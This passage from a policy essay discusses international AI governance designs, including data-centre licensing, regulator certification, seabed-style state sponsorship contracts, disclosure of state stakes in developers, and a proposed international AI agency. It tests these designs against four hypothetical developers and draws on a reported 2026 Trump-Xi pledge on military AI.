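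After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, which goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The pledge covers how militaries use AI, not how developers train it, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

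Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The Cairo Review had predicted in the summer that the talks would produce narrow understandings, such as on incident communication, while the race for more capable models continued. The results so far broadly match that prediction. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle a tariff deal and the future of their trade truce.

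## What rules would fit firms and state bodies alike?

The most promising rules attach duties to large data centres and training runs, whoever owns them. They work even when governments cannot agree on whether a developer is part of the state. But someone has to enforce them, so an agreement would probably also need outside checks on regulators and disclosure of government ties.

The four developers from the hypothetical training run are useful for testing whether a rule fits both firms and state bodies. Developers A and B are private firms, A with no government work and B with a classified contract. C's only outside voter is a state fund, and D is a state-owned laboratory.

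### Duties that follow the data centre

An agreement could set a size above which every data centre has the same duties. The operator would register the site, report large training runs and admit inspectors. The chemical weapons system works in much the same way, since a factory's duties depend on the chemicals it handles.

Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips, on conditions that could apply to firms and state bodies alike. The operator would have to account for every chip it bought, protect models from theft and report customers that train frontier models. It could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so rules that covered only developers would not apply to the companies that run the data centres.

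A size limit based on chip counts would leave gaps. Trager and colleagues also suggest licensing any model that takes more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A site with 999 H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need no data-centre licence but could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Ten such sites could reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if their connections were fast enough to train one model. To close the gaps, regulators could measure a site's total computing speed instead of counting chips, and treat linked sites as one. They would also have to lower the limits as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

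Nobody would need to trace C's shareholders or find out who gives orders to D's director. B and D cause difficulty only if they do secret work, which governments would want to exempt.

The best reply is that inspectors can count chips without learning what they are for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. This would help most at sites meant to have idle chips, since late answers would prove little in a busy military data center.

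### Certifying the regulator

Trager and colleagues propose a certifying body, an International AI Organization, that would examine a country's AI laws and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. It assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and publicly lists those with weak controls.

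Certified countries could ban exports of advanced chips to uncertified countries, in addition to banning imports of their AI products. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. The bans would then apply unless governments acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could weaken the bans.

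The scheme exempts only sensitive state projects, so D's commercial chatbot would need a regulator's approval even though the state owns D. That approval would mean little if one minister controlled both D and the regulator, so the certification standard should cover whether the regulator can act against a developer that the government owns. This would also help with C, whose state investor might oppose a costly safety order.

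The main objection is that a certificate describes a regulatory system, not a particular training run. A competent regulator can still miss a violation or decide to ignore one. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to provide a "firewall" for firms' secrets, but this would also hold back evidence that a rival government might want before trusting the regulator.

Their best reply comes from aviation, where certification does not stop governments from making their own judgements. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner from the Egyptian resort crashed in the Sinai. A government that doubted another country's AI regulator could likewise restrict AI imports from that country. This threat would work better against a small country than against the United States or China, whose markets and technology others would hesitate to give up.

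The scheme would also leave out B's classified project. Trager and colleagues defend starting with civilian AI on the grounds that private firms build most advanced models and arms control is slow. They also hope that civilian rules will give governments practice in monitoring AI before they try to regulate military systems. Starting with civilian AI is a reasonable way to make commercial products safer, but it is much less reassuring as a way to stop secret training runs.

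### Making the developer and its state both responsible

An agreement could instead place separate duties on the developer and its government. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which controls seabed mining beyond national jurisdiction, has long used this approach. It signs exploration contracts with companies, state enterprises and governments. National agencies did most of the exploring until private companies joined in 2010, according to the ISA's *Exploration Contracts* page.

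The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026. In nine, the contractor is a government or ministry, such as the government of India or Russia's natural resources ministry. The other 22 each have at least one sponsoring state, and their contractors include the private company UK Seabed Resources and the Chinese state enterprise China Minmetals.

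The seabed treaty's rules reach companies through state sponsorship. The fullest account of a sponsor's duties is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

| Contractor | Does it need a sponsor? | What must the state do? |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Yes, from its state of nationality and from any other state that controls it | Make every reasonable effort to ensure that the company complies |
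| State enterprise | Yes, on the same terms | The same |
| Government | No | Comply with the treaty itself |

A sponsoring state owes "due diligence". It must pass suitable laws, supervise the contractor and enforce the contractor's duties, but it does not guarantee that the contractor will obey the rules. The standard is stricter for riskier activities. A private agreement between the state and the contractor is not enough, partly because outsiders might never see it.

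A sponsor that has met this standard does not have to pay for damage the contractor causes, even if the contractor cannot pay. The judges suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund for such cases. An AI agreement might need one too, since a serious accident could cost more than a developer is worth.

Under an AI version, Developer A would promise to give an international agency reports and access, and its government would accept a separate duty to supervise it. Developer B's contract would have to specify which secret work it excluded. Developer C would need only its home state as sponsor, because its founders control it. If a foreign government's fund later gained control, that government would also have to become a sponsor, and the two states would normally share liability.

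As part of the government, D would need no sponsor, and the state would have to comply directly. If the government turned D into a separate company, the state would owe only due diligence, even if the same people still ran the laboratory. Attributing a company's conduct to the state whenever the state owns a majority of it would remove this advantage.

Private developers would probably object to answering to two authorities. The seabed rules only partly solve this problem. A sponsor may set stricter environmental standards than the ISA's, but according to the 2011 opinion, its laws may provide for coordination with the ISA to avoid duplicated work. An AI agreement could go further by having developers send one report to both authorities. The international testing system for electrical equipment, which Trager and colleagues describe, is a precedent because it forbids countries to repeat each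 other's tests. Developers that already deal with several national regulators might even save work.

A developer would have a less obvious reason to sign. A mining company needs the ISA's permission because no country owns the international seabed, but a developer can train a model without asking any international body. Governments would have to require the contract in national law or make it a condition for buying advanced chips.

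### A mining company with two routes to the seabed

The ISA's system has recently come under strain because a contractor's parent company sought permission from another government. NORI and TOML, subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company (TMC), hold ISA contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In 2025 another subsidiary, TMC USA, asked the American government for permits to explore and mine many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

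The United States has not joined the treaty that created the ISA, and it issues seabed permits under its own 1980 law. The validity of those permits under international law is disputed. In November 2026, TMC said it expected a US permit decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

In July 2025 the ISA began investigating whether the subsidiaries were still complying with their contracts. In June 2026 NORI asked the tribunal to stop the ISA from cancelling its contract, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. TOML also brought a case. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious proceedings in the seabed chamber's history. On 18 July the tribunal let the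 inquiry continue but told the ISA to respect the companies' right to a fair process.

The ISA's council extended NORI's contract for five years that same month, after finding that NORI had met the renewal criteria. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, said the decision cast doubt on the ISA's ability to enforce its own rules. The ISA could reply that the American application came from a different company. An AI contract should therefore bind the developer's whole corporate group.

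The risk of evasion could be greater in AI than in mining, because a developer can rent chips in a country outside the agreement, while a mining company cannot move the minerals. The case also shows one attraction of direct contracts for private firms: a firm can challenge an international agency before independent judges without waiting for its government to do so.

### Disclosing stakes and separating roles

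Governments could also disclose their ties to developers and keep the office that owns a developer separate from the one that regulates it. The OECD's guidelines on the corporate governance of state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024, already recommend this separation and advise governments to publish regular reports on the companies they own. The guidelines are not binding, and China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not OECD members.

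The Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards that sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008, cover state investors. Under them, a fund should publish its purpose, disclose any non-financial aims that influence its investments and explain its general approach to voting its shares in listed companies. The voting standard would not apply to a fund's shares in an unlisted developer such as DeepSeek.

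An AI agreement could turn these recommendations into duties. Each government would have to declare its shares, votes, vetoes, board seats and contracts, name the officials responsible for ownership and for regulation, and report changes promptly. The case of UK Seabed Resources shows why prompt reporting matters. After its parent company, Loke, went bankrupt, another company, Glomar, took over Loke's rights and obligations. The British government then had to decide whether to remain the sponsor, and it confirmed in November 2025 that it would.

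The ISA's disclosure rules would be too weak for AI. At the time of the 2011 opinion, a sponsor had to file a certificate accepting responsibility, but it did not have to show the ISA any agreement with the contractor. The ISA's list of contracts includes each contractor and sponsor but not the companies' owners.

Disclosure would reveal the most about C, because other governments would learn that a state fund held the only outside vote. It would reveal less about B, because the government might admit that a classified contract existed but keep its purpose secret. For D, separating roles would matter more than disclosure, because everyone would already know who owned the laboratory.

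Separation may exist only on paper, since both offices answer to the same political leaders. This is a serious weakness where the regulator has no legal protection. Separation can still work, as when Japan's nuclear regulator acted against the state-controlled Tokyo Electric. False declarations would also be easier to expose than secret training runs, because investigators could often compare the declarations with company records.

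### How the designs could work together

| Developer | Duties on sites | Certified regulators | Contract and sponsor | Disclosure and separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: private, no government work | Full duties | Strong if the regulator is competent | Firm and state make separate promises | Little to disclose |
| B: private, classified contract | Full duties, but weaker checks on secret halls | Secret project excluded | Contract must list its exclusions | Shows that the contract exists |
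| C: private, state fund votes | Full duties | Regulator must be free to act against the fund's interests | Usually one sponsor | Shows the fund's vote |
| D: state-owned laboratory | Full duties, but weaker checks on secret halls | Weak if one minister controls both sides | The state is on both sides | Puts owner and regulator in different offices |

Duties on sites are the only rules in the table that start from the same point for all four developers, so they are the best foundation. Certifiers could then test whether national regulators enforce those duties, and would use disclosures to decide where to look for conflicts of interest. Contracts would add most for A and C, which can sign on their own behalf, and least for D, because a second signature from the same government is weak evidence.

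This combination would still not guarantee access to secret halls. Governments would have to agree in the treaty on how much assurance they would accept without seeing the work.

### Could an international agency inspect a US-led project?

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that could check firms and data centres directly, as the IAEA checks nuclear plants. He expects it to develop gradually, starting with shared tests of new models and only later trying data centre inspections. Belfield sees the difference between checking firms and certifying countries as a matter of degree, so the same agency could do some of both.

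Two further proposals would support the agency. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also create a public-private partnership to train frontier models at a few very secure sites, and would eventually bring the remaining projects into it. Belfield argues that soon only the richest companies and states will be able to afford training, and that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single country or by large technology companies.

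The agency and the partnership fit together well in some ways. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, and each government in the partnership could watch the others. Duties on sites would apply to the partnership whether it counted as a company or a state body.

The rules fit less well politically. Belfield suggests that the agency could grow partly out of a network of government AI safety institutes, whose members are the United States and its allies and partners. To the Chinese government, it might look as though the same countries were training the strongest models, writing the rules and deciding who could buy chips. China takes part in the wider AI summits that would help develop the standards, but that does not by itself give it a say over inspections.

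Belfield's proposed sequence could make this worse, because it leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the partnership's five phases and trial inspections of data centres to the last of the agency's five. The partnership could therefore train frontier models for years before Chinese inspectors had any right to see its sites. China might respond by building a larger state project of its own.

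The threat of losing access to chips might not be enough to bring China into the agreement. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide, which gives the countries that host them great influence. But that influence shrinks as Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips, and China might see the agreement as another American export control.

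The two proposals would work better together if the agency were set up first and the partnership were the first project it inspected. The United States and its allies would then have to accept foreign inspectors at their most valuable sites before asking China to do the same. They might refuse, for the same reasons governments resist opening military data centres to inspectors. If they refused, China would have good reason to treat the partnership as a rival state project, however many private companies belonged to it.
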